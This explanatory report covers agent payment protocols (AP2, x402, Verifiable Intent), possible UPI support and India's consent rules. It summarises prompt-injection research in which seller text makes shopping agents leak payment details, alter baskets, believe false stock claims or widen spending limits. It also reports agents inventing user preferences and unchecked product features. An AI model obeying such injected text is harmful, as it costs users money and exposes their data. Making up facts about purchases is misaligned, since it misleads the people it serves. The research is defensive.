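Version 0.1 used different names for the mandates, and researchers still use them. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Gupta, 2026) describes an Intent Mandate for the user's goals, a Cart Mandate for the item, price and shipping, and a Payment Mandate for the transfer of money. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) uses the same names, although it tests a version 0.2 sample. The old mandates match the new ones only approximately.

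| Older name | Nearest equivalent in version 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Intent Mandate | Open Checkout Mandate, with spending limits in the open Payment Mandate |
| Cart Mandate | The merchant-signed Checkout, plus the closed Checkout Mandate that approves it |
| Payment Mandate | Closed Payment Mandate |

The biggest change is to the first record. Louck and colleagues describe the Intent Mandate as a goal in free text, such as a request for a particular running shoe in size 10. An open mandate instead consists of limits that software can check, which makes enforcement possible. But version 0.2 defines no field for the user's original sentence. If the agent turned "comfortable running shoes" into the wrong product code, the signed record would contain that code but not the request.

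### What a valid chain establishes

Suppose every check on Alice's sneakers succeeds. The merchant and the payment companies then have good evidence that a key they trust signed the limits, and that the agent named in those limits signed the purchase. They also know that nobody has altered the records and that the purchase meets every limit. With K as the set of limits, a purchase p is valid when:

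signatures and hashes match, and k(p) is true for every k in K

If K is empty, any purchase satisfies the second condition. Louck and colleagues found that the version 0.2 sample agent for purchases with the user present creates both mandates without limits, and that AP2's software treats an empty list of limits as having no violations. This matters less because that user approves the final basket herself. The sample agent for purchases with the user absent restricts the payee and the amount. Someone settling a dispute would still need to read the limits as well as confirm that the chain is valid.

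A valid chain does not show that the limits match what Alice wanted. Before she leaves, the agent is supposed to repeat back what it thinks she wants it to buy, so she can correct it. The documentation cites signed mandates as the protection against an agent that "hallucinates" a purchase. The mandates help if Alice is present and reads the screen carefully, but when she is away they stop only the mistakes that break one of her limits.

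A valid chain also doesn't show that the information behind a choice was true. The merchant's signature proves that it offered "limited edition" sneakers at $199, but not that the supply was limited. More generally, Debi and colleagues note that AP2 protects the execution of a transaction but not the reasoning that produced it. Sellers can exploit this by writing product descriptions that steer the agent's choice.

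AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, treats every AI model as a potential attacker, and relies on limits to cap the damage. How much a user can lose therefore depends on the limits in the mandate. Alice could lose at most $200 on the sneakers, but an open mandate with no maximum price gives her no such assurance. Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats even though they assumed that attackers could not forge signatures or bypass AP2's required links between records. They rated eight of these threats as high-risk in at least one configuration of the system.

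### Replay

Replay is the reuse of an authorization beyond the purchase it was for. It can happen by accident if an agent sends an order, loses its connection and resends the order, and the merchant ships the goods twice. An attacker might also copy a mandate from a debugging log and present it to a different shop.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, studied this problem at eBay before version 0.2 came out. They simulated agents sending many payment requests at once, including repeated mandates and mandates redirected to the wrong merchant or task. A verifier that checked only the signature and expiry date stopped none of the attacks, which was almost guaranteed because a copied mandate still has a valid signature.

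Their more useful finding is that repetition and redirection need different remedies. To stop repetition, their verifier recorded the nonce in each mandate and refused it the second time. To stop redirection, it also compared a hash of the purchase's circumstances with one inside the signed mandate:

H(task, agent, merchant, permitted action)

With both checks in place, the verifier stopped every attack in the simulation. It took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests a second.

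Version 0.2 deals with most of these cases by linking the records more tightly.

| Attempted reuse | Rule in version 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Payment Mandate with another basket | It must refer to its own Checkout |
| Closed Checkout Mandate in another shopping session | The merchant must compare its hash with the latest Checkout |
| Open mandate in the hands of another agent | Only the agent whose key it names can close it |
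| Closed mandate with a different open mandate | It must contain the hash of its own open mandate |
| Several purchases under one single-use open mandate | The agent must wait for a rejection before trying again, and payment companies may refuse overlapping mandates |

The last rule is the weakest because it puts the main duty on the shopping agent, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker. Payment companies may refuse a second purchase but don't have to. AP2 suggests letting ordinary code control the agent's key, so that the AI model cannot sign twice. This would prevent the model from signing twice by mistake, but it would not stop a developer from writing code that does so on purpose. Aviv and colleagues' security requirements instead make whoever verifies a closed mandate responsible for refusing it if it has already been used.

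Somebody also has to keep a running total of what the agent spends under a reusable mandate. Suppose Alice's open mandate has a budget of 2,000 rupees and allows two cards from different credential providers. If each provider sees only its own payments, the agent could spend 2,000 rupees on each card. AP2 requires the total to include every approved payment, but doesn't specify a way for two providers to share it.

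### Verifiable Intent and x402

Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent to work with AP2. Google describes it as a tamper-proof log of the agent actions a user has authorized. Louck and colleagues classify it as proof after the event, which helps settle disputes but does not stop a bad purchase. According to PYMNTS, a FIDO working group is using both AP2 and Verifiable Intent to develop specifications for agent purchases.

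The American cryptocurrency company Coinbase created x402, which agents already use to pay for online resources. A website replies to the agent's request with a price, and the agent sends back a signed payment in a stablecoin, a digital token that tracks the value of a currency such as the dollar. A company called a facilitator usually submits the payment to a blockchain. In the most common version, the signature covers the payer, the payee, the exact amount, a time window and a random single-use number called a nonce, but not what the agent is buying.

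*Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested what this omission allows, using local copies of the software that runs real stablecoin payments. In all 300 trials, a payment for one order could be presented as payment for another order at the same price. Replacing the random nonce with a hash of the order's terms made the substitution fail every time. This fix uses the same idea as the shared hash in AP2, and it required no change to the stablecoin.

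They also examined 26,653 payments in the stablecoin USDC on Base, Coinbase's blockchain network. For 98.7% of them, anyone who had obtained the signed payment could have submitted it. That person could not have raised the amount or changed the payee, so the figure does not mean that thieves could have emptied those accounts.

| Protocol | What someone signs | Main use of the signature |
|---|---|---|
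| AP2 | Limits, basket and payment | The merchant and payment companies check it before the purchase |
| Verifiable Intent | A log of authorized agent actions | Evidence of what the user authorized |
| x402 | Payer, payee, amount, time window and nonce | The stablecoin's own program checks it before moving money |

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol differs in that its signature covers the agent's request to a web page. Agents can settle AP2 purchases through x402, but the blockchain enforces only what the x402 signature covers. With card payments, the bank that issued a restricted token can check the merchant, the amount and the expiry date before money moves. You et al. argue that a mandate needs this kind of enforcer, because a limit that the payment system cannot read depends on the honesty of whoever holds the signed payment.

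### What UPI would need

AP2's first version concentrated on cards, where the merchant requests the money. In an account-to-account system such as UPI, the payer's bank sends it. Support for UPI and Brazil's Pix is planned for later. The specification already includes "UPI" as an example of a payment method, but only as a label. NPCI, the RBI and the banks would have to change UPI so that it acts on AP2's records. The changes below are inferred from the two designs.

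Alice's encrypted PIN, which is valid for only one payee and one amount, is already close to a closed Payment Mandate, but it lacks the hash of the basket. NPCI would have to add a field for the hash, and someone would have to verify it before the payment went through. NPCI's code could also serve as the trusted surface, but it would need to show Alice the goods or the limits as well as the amount.

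When Alice is away, she cannot enter a PIN. Her bank would need permission to accept her signed limits and her agent's signature in place of a PIN, and the RBI would have to decide how this fits its two-factor rule. The exemption for recurring payments relies on her having already approved the first one. Banks would also need a trusted list of agents' keys, or of the companies that vouch for them. NPCI's proposed Unified Agent Protocol might supply this list.

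The order of events would matter more than it does with cards. A merchant taking a card can check the basket against Alice's limits before requesting payment. In AP2's outline for payments sent by the payer's side, the credential provider may start the transfer as soon as it has verified the Payment Mandate. The money could therefore arrive before the merchant has checked the basket, and if the check failed, Alice would have to wait for a refund. Reserve Pay might solve this, because her bank could hold the money until the merchant accepted the Checkout Mandate.

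UPI is better placed than the card networks to track mandates and budgets because all its payments pass through NPCI. NPCI could keep one list of used mandates and one running total for each budget, even if Alice had accounts at several banks. UPI handles about 9,500 payments a second on average, close to the highest rate in Lan and colleagues' simulation. Peaks are higher, and a national system has to survive failures that a simulation leaves out, but NPCI would need to run the extra check only on agent payments.

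Merchants would probably take longer to adapt. An online grocer can sign a digital basket fairly easily, but a street stall that takes UPI through a printed QR code has no basket to sign. An agent paying there could prove the payee and the amount, but not what Alice was supposed to get.

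## Valid signatures on the wrong purchase

An agent decides what to buy before anyone signs a mandate. It takes the user's request, searches the shops, reads the results and fills a basket. The signatures then protect that basket whether or not it holds what the user wanted.

The AI model inside the agent receives the user's request, the sellers' product descriptions and the replies from the agent's tools as one long text input. The tools are programs the agent calls to search a catalogue, fetch a price or look up a card. Sellers therefore write part of the text the model reasons from. Suppose Alice asks her agent for a rice cooker big enough for four people. Her basket could be wrong for any of these reasons.

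| Cause | What happens |
|---|---|
| False product information | A seller writes that the cheaper cooker is no longer available, and the agent buys the expensive one |
| Injected instruction | Text in a product description tells agents to add a set of pans, and the agent does so |
| Poisoned tool result | Someone has tampered with a price tool so that it leaves out the cheapest shop |
| The agent's own mistake | The agent reads the size wrongly and buys a cooker for two |

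Agents should be as suspicious of tools as they are of product pages. Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's guidance for website and agent developers, warns that a tool's description or output may contain instructions to leak data or act without authorization. It recommends limiting how much outside text an agent takes in and confirming actions with the user.

### Attacks on AP2's sample agent

Debi and colleagues published an early test of prompt injection against AP2 in January 2026. They built a shopping agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model and always asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten ordinary trials, the agent never put an irrelevant product first. When they hid an instruction in one product's description, the agent put that product first in all ten trials, and in six the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request. In another ten trials, a malicious user tried to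 persuade the agent to reveal other customers' data and succeeded twice.

With so few trials, two successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 51%. The shoe test also measured only which product the agent ranked first, and a bad ranking may not lead to a signed purchase.

Louck and colleagues built on this study and followed the attacks further. They ran Google's AP2 sample software unmodified, using the agent meant for purchases with the user present. In their tests, the user is honest and the attacker is a seller who controls only its own listings and offers. The three attacks differ in what the seller's text corrupts.

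| Attack | Effect | Model | Trials | Success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential attack ("Vault Whisper") | The agent fetches another customer's payment details | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% (79–96%) |
| Basket attack ("Branded Whisper") | The signed basket has an extra item, a changed price or a wrong total | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% (42–69%) |
| Selection attack ("Selection Whisper") | A false claim leads the agent to recommend a more expensive product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% (63–81%) |

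The sample agents use the Flash-Lite models by default. The "payment details" were labels such as a card's brand and last four digits, and all the customers were fictional. Such a leak would expose private information but would not by itself let a thief spend from the card. Google accepted the researchers' report of the credential attack as a bug of moderate severity.

These rates show what a persistent attacker can achieve. The researchers tried three sets of wordings and changed nothing else. The credential attack succeeded 32% of the time with the first set, 60% with the second and 90% with the third, while the basket attack succeeded 14%, 34% and 56% of the time. A seller who wrote one crude instruction and never tested it would probably do worse, but a fraudster can rehearse on the public sample software for almost nothing. The researchers spent $7.35 running the 1,440 main test scenarios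 across eight models.

Newer models were not reliably safer. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted the selection attack's false claim in 23.3% of trials, compared with 73.3% for the model that replaced it. Rates for the 17 Google models, from small open ones to the Pro versions, ranged between those two figures. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accepted the claim in 41.1% of trials and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 1.2%. Claude Opus 5 otherwise declined to recommend the unfamiliar premium brand, asked the merchant whether the cheaper product was in stock, or suggested something else. The tests predate Google's Gemini 4.

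The selection attack does not depend on AP2. The researchers repeated it on two unrelated systems for connecting agents, and it worked in 30 of 30 trials on one and 29 of 30 on the other. Without the false claim, neither agent ever chose the expensive product. Any agent that reads sellers' text and chooses for a buyer is exposed to the same attack.

### Why a false claim is harder to refuse than a command

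Product descriptions shouldn't contain commands for an agent, so a model can learn to ignore any that appear and lose almost nothing. It doesn't need to know whether the seller is honest to do this. But an agent can't ignore the facts stated in product descriptions, because it needs them to shop.

Suppose 99 out of 100 sellers who say a product is discontinued are telling the truth. An agent that always believed them would be wrong once, compared with 99 times if it never did. But always believing sellers rewards those who lie, so the share of false claims would probably rise. The agent can avoid this only by checking the claim with another source, which takes time and may be impossible if the seller also controls the stock information.

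Louck and colleagues tested how AI models respond when a seller's text explicitly instructs them to promote a product, and when it gives a false reason for choosing the product. Recent Claude Opus models followed the instruction in 3.3% to 4.4% of scenarios, while two of xAI's Grok models followed it in 52.2% and 58.9%. Across 27 models from six organisations, the false reason was accepted 71.8% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the instruction in 7 of 90 scenarios (8%) but accepted the false reason in 9 of 32 (28%). The two tests used different scenarios, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, rejected the false reason nearly every time, which suggests that developers can train models to check such claims.

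The researchers also tested a false claim on Google's consumer assistant. The assistant rejected the claim in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat, but recommended the expensive product in all 12 trials when it read the same sentence on a web page. Three other wordings succeeded in 7, 11 and 12 of 12 trials, and a page without the claim never changed the recommendation. There were few trials and the assistant was only giving advice, but the difference matters because a shopping agent gets nearly all its product information from pages it fetches.

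Manic (2026) reports in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* that nine models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of 6,156 Christmas shopping runs. Claude Opus was the only model that never bought one.

### A-VIP, a defence that checks the basket

Louck and colleagues also propose a defence called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection). Its main checks compare the agent's actions against the user's login, her request and the products the agent displayed. These checks do not assess whether a seller's text is honest.

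A-VIP counters the credential attack by changing how the agent asks for a card. In the sample software, the agent sends the credential provider a customer's e-mail address, so a seller can persuade the agent to send someone else's. With A-VIP, the agent sends only the identifier of the current session, so it cannot name another customer. The credential provider works out who is logged in and returns a single-use token that expires and is tied to that session, basket and merchant. The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary access check at the credential provider would also prevent the leak, but A-VIP also prevents the token from being reused with another merchant or basket.

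Against the basket attack, A-VIP records the identifier, price and currency of each product when the agent displays it. It accepts the signed basket only if every line matches that record, no quantity exceeds what the user asked for, and the sum is right:

total = Σ (displayed price × quantity)

The payment must also go to the merchant that displayed the product. If Alice's agent displayed a cooker at 2,400 rupees and the basket also holds pans for 900, the check fails because there is no record of the pans. If the seller leaves the pans off the list but still charges 3,300 rupees, the check fails because the displayed price was 2,400.

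These comparisons rejected all seven kinds of basket corruption that the researchers defined. The researchers also report no false alarms, but this claim rests mainly on the reasoning that an honest basket matches its own listing. False alarms are more likely in real shops. A basket would fail if it included tax or delivery charges that the agent had not displayed and the user had not authorized. It would also fail if the shop honestly raised its price between display and checkout, although Alice might want to know about that change before paying.

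The same checks accepted all 68 baskets produced by successful selection attacks. This was the correct result, because each basket held a real product at its displayed price. The lie affected why the product was chosen, and no signed record contains that reason. Software cannot tell from the basket whether Alice was misled or wanted an expensive rice cooker.

A-VIP therefore falls back on price. If Alice has set no budget and the basket costs more than the cheapest product that meets her stated requirements, it asks her to confirm the purchase. This rule flagged all 68 manipulated baskets. The researchers also tested the rule on 24 honest requests for which the more expensive product was correct. It interrupted all 16 buyers who had stated no budget and none of the eight who had stated one.

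Louck and colleagues write that stating a budget removes the unnecessary questions without reducing coverage. That seems true only of a tight budget. If Alice allows 3,000 rupees and a suitable cooker costs 1,800, a seller could steer her agent to one at 2,900, and the rule as they describe it would not require the agent to ask her. Nor would it require the agent to ask about an unsuitable product that was the cheapest, or an accessory bundled into a single listing.

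Many people may not mind the questions. In a survey of 25,590 people cited by *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), 74% would hand routine shopping tasks to an agent, but only about one in ten would let it complete a purchase by itself. The rule still depends on people reading the question before they tap "yes".

A-VIP's weakest component is a scanner that looks for suspicious text. It wrongly blocked 12% of 50 difficult but honest samples, and attackers who used other AI models to reword their instructions got 79% of the basket attacks past it. For that reason, the researchers treat it as a secondary layer. The rest of A-VIP adds only milliseconds to a purchase, but credential providers and merchants' payment companies would have to change their systems together.

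### AP2's reply, and the empty limits

AP2 sets enforced limits meant to cap the damage a manipulated agent can do, so it doesn't rely on agents resisting manipulation. This is a strong defence because a credential provider can refuse a payment above 3,000 rupees without knowing why the agent chose a cooker. The limit works whichever model the agent uses and however clever the seller's wording is, even while prompt injection remains unsolved.

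However, the sample agent that Louck and colleagues attacked leaves its limits empty, so AP2 had nothing to enforce. A user approving the final basket could catch a wrong price or an extra item, but she would take a false claim about stock as a good reason to pay more. The agent is sample code rather than a finished product, but a developer who copies it will start without limits.

The sample agent for absent users does set limits on payee and amount. Louck and colleagues also applied these two limits to the results of successful attacks on the 27 models.

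| What the attack did | Successful attacks | Result of the two checks |
|---|---|---|
| Redirected the payment | 634 | The payee list stopped all of them |
| Raised the price from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A maximum set at the requested price stopped all of them |
| Promoted a more expensive product | 567 | A tight maximum stopped all of them, but a generous one would not |
| Added an item without changing the total | 597 | Neither check stopped any of them |

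AP2's reply therefore holds up well for payees and prices, if someone fills in the limits. Its rule that a basket may contain only the listed products should also catch an added item, but the researchers did not apply that rule here. They also did not run the selection attack live against the agent for absent users. No mandate limit can stop the credential attack, because the agent looks up payment details before there is a basket to check.

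### How a seller could widen the limit

An attacker may also be able to influence the limits themselves. Aviv and colleagues demonstrate this with a user who wants one camera for at most $50. Her shopping agent consists of several smaller agents, one of which should flag any proposed mandate that exceeds her request. A software update has made that agent too willing to accept explanations.

The seller's catalogue states that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom". The seller's price tool then returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee. The shopping agent uses this output to fill in the open mandate, which therefore allows up to $80 and doesn't restrict who receives the money. The checking agent accepts the seller's explanation, and so does the user when the approval screen repeats it. The seller later charges $80 for the same camera, which is within the limit, and every signature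 is valid.

The remedy is to treat a seller's terms as information about the sale, never as permission to spend more. Ordinary code outside the AI model should compare the spending maximum with the limit the user set and refuse a higher one unless she explicitly agrees.

The camera case is one of five demonstrations in a survey of AP2's weaknesses by Aviv and colleagues. They divided a purchase into five phases, from setting up keys to storing the records. They described five ways of building the system: one agent on each side, agents with separate tools, teams of agents, a marketplace, and a tool server that both sides share. They then used MAESTRO, a framework for finding threats to systems of AI agents, to work out who could attack each part, with what access and for what purpose. They identified 48 threats in five families.

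| Family | Threats | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated meaning | 10 | Catalogue text changes what the agent puts in a mandate |
| Spoofed authority | 9 | A thief signs with someone else's key |
| Subverted software or sources of trust | 13 | A false tool answers in place of the real one |
| Broken links between records | 9 | Someone reuses a mandate |
| Missing accountability | 7 | A marketplace hides which seller was responsible |

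To rank the threats, the researchers averaged two scores out of ten. One measures severity in the way security specialists do for ordinary software, and the other measures how far the threat involves features of AI agents, such as unpredictability and planning. They reduced the result by 3% because the attacks were demonstrations that nobody had seen in real use:

risk = 0.97 × (severity + agent features) ÷ 2

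Poisoning the agent's input before signing scores 0.97 × (8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2, or 7.2. Eight threats reached 7.0, the threshold for "high", in at least one system design. Reusing a mandate is more severe, at 8.9, but depends less on AI, and it scores 6.3 in the simplest design. The ranking is therefore a guide to where agents make things worse, and some of the other 40 threats could be just as harmful.

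Eight outside specialists scored a sample of the threats using the same rules, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the original risk band. This shows that people can apply the rules consistently, but not that the rules weigh the threats correctly. An automated tool based on an older method found only 32 of the 48 threats and missed four of the ten in the "manipulated meaning" family.

The other four demonstrations have less to do with product choice. In one, a competitor's tool with a look-alike name collects transaction details and uses them to send instructions to a credential provider. In another, a credential provider that serves many merchants gives one of them a payment token that belongs to a rival's customer. A third attack moves the purchase to an older version of AP2 with weaker protection. In the last, a fraudster's agent reports that a stolen card is low-risk, and the payment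 companies skip their extra check. Together with the camera case, these cover all eight high-rated threats.

The researchers ran all five demonstrations on their own test system because there was no complete public one. Each demonstration depends on a particular weakness that a careful developer could avoid, such as a credential provider that accepts unsigned risk information. The study shows that these failures are possible, but not how many real services will have them. Automatic checks may also miss some of them. The researchers' own scanner detected every threat they tested for in the design with a shared tool server, but it missed two of the five, including poisoned input, in the design with teams of agents.

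### Wrong purchases when nobody is attacking

Agents also buy the wrong things from honest shops. In November 2026 Visa published a test in which 22 agents each made 15 attempts to shop for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. Another AI agent played the buyer. It had a list of needs but volunteered only some, so the shopping agent had to ask about the rest. About 57% of attempts succeeded (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*). The best two agents, from Google and Meta, succeeded in 82% of theirs. Fewer than 43% of all attempts ended in a wrong purchase, because the unsuccessful ones include cases in which an agent found nothing suitable.

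Unstated needs also caused many of the failures in a larger test. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) gave seven models 662 shopping tasks based on real Amazon products. Some requirements were in the request, some were in the shopper's profile, and the agent could learn others only by asking. Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate, recommended a correct product 57.1% of the time. GPT-5.4 met 88% of the requirements in the request but only about 70% of those in the profile or available by asking. It nearly always read the profile, so it missed requirements there because it didn't use what it had read. These models are older than those in Visa's test.

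Averages like these can hide how errors are distributed. The tasks had about ten requirements each, and Claude Opus 4.6 met 76.6% of them. If its misses had been random, it would have met all ten requirements in only 0.766¹⁰, or 7%, of tasks. Its actual score was eight times higher, so its misses must have clustered in particular tasks. Such an agent may repeatedly fail a shopper with unusual needs, even if it works very well for shoppers with simple ones.

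*Shopping Companion* (2026) analysed 69 failed attempts by GPT-5. In 27 of them, the agent claimed that a product had some feature, such as being safe for pets, without checking the product's details. In seven, it invented a user preference. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) tested models that anyone can download and run. The most successful model achieved the shopper's goal 66% of the time, and about 11% of the items in its final baskets did not belong there.

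Agents also stop looking too soon. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested them in shops designed to steer buyers towards certain products. When one product became more prominent, the number of agents that looked at it rose from 45 to 60 out of 60, but the number that bought it rose from none to 48. In the hardest version, one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models failed 50 times, each time buying an acceptable product from the first of 88 pages and never reaching the best one. Human shoppers do this too, and such a purchase wouldn't break a price limit or look wrong on a receipt.

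A tool can mislead an agent by accident. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) put errors into shopping tools' results without any warning, which roughly halved the success of ten recent models. Errors that the tool reported did less harm, presumably because the agent knew to try again.

The best current models do much better at handling money than at choosing products. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), 12 models bought financial data from simulated sellers in 80 tasks, making real payments in a stablecoin. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. Across all 12 models, 94% of attempts succeeded on tasks about staying within a budget, and 85% succeeded on tasks about calculation and accounting. Some of these tasks may have included dishonest sellers, so some failures may have resulted from deception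 rather than honest mistakes.

The weaker models made errors that simple software could prevent. When sellers requested a second payment for data the agents had already bought, the agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid all nine. Chen and colleagues, whose company runs a service that connects agents to AI models, recommend checking receipts and list prices before each payment. Such checks would stop Alice's agent from paying twice for a rice cooker, but not from buying one that was too small.

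## Consent given by or through an agent

An agent that shops for Alice may also need to share her data. If she asks it to find her a loan, for example, lenders will want to see her bank statements. In India, lenders can get these through an Account Aggregator, which records her permission in a consent artefact. The artefact authorises data sharing much as a mandate authorises payments.

### How a bank statement reaches a lender

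Alice first links her HDFC account to an aggregator. The later steps follow the *Consent Workflow* from Sahamati, the system's industry alliance, and the *Account Aggregator (AA) API* from ReBIT, the RBI's technology subsidiary.

1. The lender sends the aggregator a request that specifies the type of data, the purpose and how long it wants access.
2. The aggregator creates a consent artefact, marks it as pending and shows Alice the request.
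3. Alice approves or refuses in the aggregator's own app.
4. If she approves, the aggregator issues the signed artefact, and the lender uses it to ask for the data.
5. HDFC encrypts the data and sends it through the aggregator to the lender, which decrypts it.

The table lists the artefact's main fields. Most of the sample values come from Sahamati's *Consent Artefact*, an example for a loan application. The account type and date range come from *Request Consent*, a sample for developers.

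| Field | What it records | Sample value |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Whose data it is | Her identifier at the aggregator |
| DataProvider | Who holds the data | A bank |
| DataConsumer | Who will receive it | A lender |
| Purpose | Why the recipient wants it | Code 103 |
| consentTypes | Kinds of information | Profile, summary and transactions |
| fiTypes | Kinds of account | Deposit |
| FIDataRange | The period the data covers | December 2018 to July 2020 |
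| consentStart, consentExpiry | When the permission begins and ends | 6 to 26 December 2019 |
| fetchType | One delivery or repeated ones | One-time |
| consentMode | Whether the recipient may keep the data or only view it | Store |
| DataLife | How long the recipient may keep it | A number of days, months or years |

The RBI's 2016 rules also required the artefact to include the aggregator's signature and an address for notifications sent each time someone uses the artefact, according to the law firm AMLEGALS's *Consent management and data protection in the account aggregator ecosystem*. The RBI issued new directions in November 2025. In its notice on the draft, it described them as consolidating the existing rules "as-is".

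None of these fields shows whether Alice or her software pressed "approve". The aggregator signs the artefact, so the signature proves only that the aggregator recorded an approval from her account.

One approval can also let a lender fetch a borrower's data repeatedly for two years without asking again, as in Sahamati's sample for monitoring a loan. Sahamati argues that this lets lenders contact borrowers early when their finances get worse.

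### Informed, specific and revocable

India's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (official text, India Code, 2023) requires consent to be "free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous", and the person must give it by a clear affirmative action. Consent covers only the data needed for the stated purpose. If a telemedicine app asks for a patient's phone contacts and she agrees, her consent doesn't extend to the contacts, because the app doesn't need them to provide medical care.

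The company must first give her a notice in plain language. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) require the notice to itemise the data, state the purpose and be understandable on its own. She must be able to withdraw her consent about as easily as she gave it. If she withdraws it, the company must stop using her data within a reasonable time, but its earlier use of the data remains lawful.

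These duties do not apply until 13 May 2027, as Rijo (2026) notes in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*. The Data Protection Board, which will enforce them, had no chairperson or members in mid-November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). The RBI's rules for aggregators already apply but cover only financial data.

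The Act creates one official go-between, the Consent Manager, through which a person can give, review and withdraw consent. Companies worth at least 20 million rupees (about $210,000) have been able to apply for registration since November 2026, according to IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026). A Consent Manager must be unable to read the data it passes on, must avoid conflicts of interest with the companies that want the data, and cannot subcontract its duties. An ordinary AI assistant would struggle to meet these conditions, since it normally reads whatever it handles and its developer may rent the underlying model from someone else. Even a registered Consent Manager provides a platform on which the person consents, and the Act does not mention letting it decide for her.

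### Explaining, approving and receiving

How well an agent fits this standard depends on what the agent does. No Indian court or regulator appears to have ruled on any of the cases below, so the answers are interpretations of the Act.

An agent that only explains a request causes the fewest legal problems, because Alice still approves the request herself and can withdraw her consent later. However, a bad summary could mislead her. Suppose the lender asks for two years of repeated access, and the agent tells her that the lender "wants to see your bank statement". Her consent may well be valid because the lender's notice was accurate, even though she misunderstood what she agreed to. The agent's developer could reduce this risk by having ordinary code copy the recipient, the end date and the number of deliveries from the request into the summary, so that the AI model cannot leave them out.

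An agent that approves requests under a standing instruction is harder to fit into the Act. Alice might tell her agent to share her statements with any lender that offers a good rate. When she gives that instruction, she doesn't know which lenders will ask, what data they will want or how long they will keep it. The lender's notice arrives later, and only the agent reads it. On a strict reading, her consent is neither informed nor specific. The Act lets parents act for children and lawful guardians for some people with disabilities, but it has no similar provision for software.

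A looser reading would treat the agent as a tool that carries out a choice Alice has already made. This is more plausible if she has named one lender, one account, six months of transactions and a single delivery. Her instruction would then be about as specific as the two-year loan consent, in which the borrower also approves later transfers in advance. But software can check dates and recipients exactly, while it can't check a purpose as precisely. The label in the developers' sample, "Wealth management service", could cover both advice and a sales pitch.

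Lenders also have a reason to be cautious, because if anyone challenges the consent, the lender must prove that it gave Alice notice and that she consented. A log showing that her agent clicked "approve" 0.2 seconds after the request arrived would be poor evidence of either. Alice can't easily withdraw a consent she doesn't know about, so the agent would at least have to tell her about every approval and keep a list.

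An agent may also receive the data. In *Regulatory Framework for Account Aggregators* (Rao, 2021), a deputy governor of the RBI explained that aggregators may share data only with regulated financial entities. A bank's agent could therefore receive Alice's statements from an aggregator, but an agent run by an ordinary AI company could not. That agent could still get them through Alice, who is allowed to see her own data, by reading her screen or opening a file she has downloaded. The artefact's limits on storage and purpose would not bind this agent, because they apply to the recipient the artefact names.

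Withdrawing consent from the lender would not remove the copy in the agent's memory. Alice would have to withdraw consent separately from the agent's developer, and the developer might not be allowed to delete the copy immediately. From May 2027, the rules require companies to keep personal data and processing logs for at least a year after each use. In the ministry's example, an e-book shop must keep a customer's order details for that long even if she deletes her account.

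The agent can also give data away when the company has not asked for consent. The Act lets a company use data that a person has voluntarily provided for a stated purpose, unless she has objected. If the agent fills in an optional box for Alice's income, the company might argue that she volunteered it.

### The Airtel Payments Bank case

In 2017, one fingerprint at a phone shop could change where a person's government subsidy went. No AI was involved, but the case shows that an approval can have major consequences the person doesn't know about.

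The Indian government had told phone companies to verify every mobile number against Aadhaar. Airtel, one of the largest operators, also used this check to open accounts for customers at its sister company, Airtel Payments Bank. This affected nearly 3.1 million customers, according to The Quint's *Moral Of The Airtel Payments Bank Story* (2017).

Many of these customers received a subsidy for cooking gas. They paid the full price for a cylinder, and the government then sent part of the money back. NPCI kept a directory, called a mapper, that paired each Aadhaar number with the bank that should receive such payments. UIDAI's *Process for placing and overriding bank accounts on Aadhaar Payment Bridge* (2017) and The Quint's report together explain how the money moved:

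1. Before the visit, the mapper paired the customer's Aadhaar number with her usual bank.
2. She gave a fingerprint to keep her phone number, and Airtel opened a bank account for her.
3. Airtel put the new account on the mapper. Under NPCI's rule, the account linked most recently became the default, so it replaced the old one.
4. The next subsidy went to her Aadhaar number as usual and arrived in the new account. So did later ones.

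Nobody had to ask a recipient again, or tell the gas company, before her subsidy went to a different account. UIDAI received complaints from people who didn't know where their subsidy had gone. Some found the money but could not withdraw it, because payments banks had too few branches and cash points in rural areas. UIDAI added that many other banks were also replacing people's default accounts without informed consent.

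A.P. Hota, a former head of NPCI, thought Airtel had probably obtained consent "technically". BloombergQuint visited a shop in Mumbai and found that the application form did not mention a bank account. The form's terms referred to a service called Airtel Money and gave a web address that redirected to the bank's page. A lawyer said shop staff could select several services in a sales app, and the customer then approved them all with one fingerprint.

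Airtel agreed to return 1.9 billion rupees (about $30 million at the time), or roughly 600 rupees for each affected customer. The petroleum minister later told parliament that Airtel had repaid the money with interest, according to the Ministry of Petroleum and Natural Gas's *Gas Subsidy Through Post Offices* (2018).

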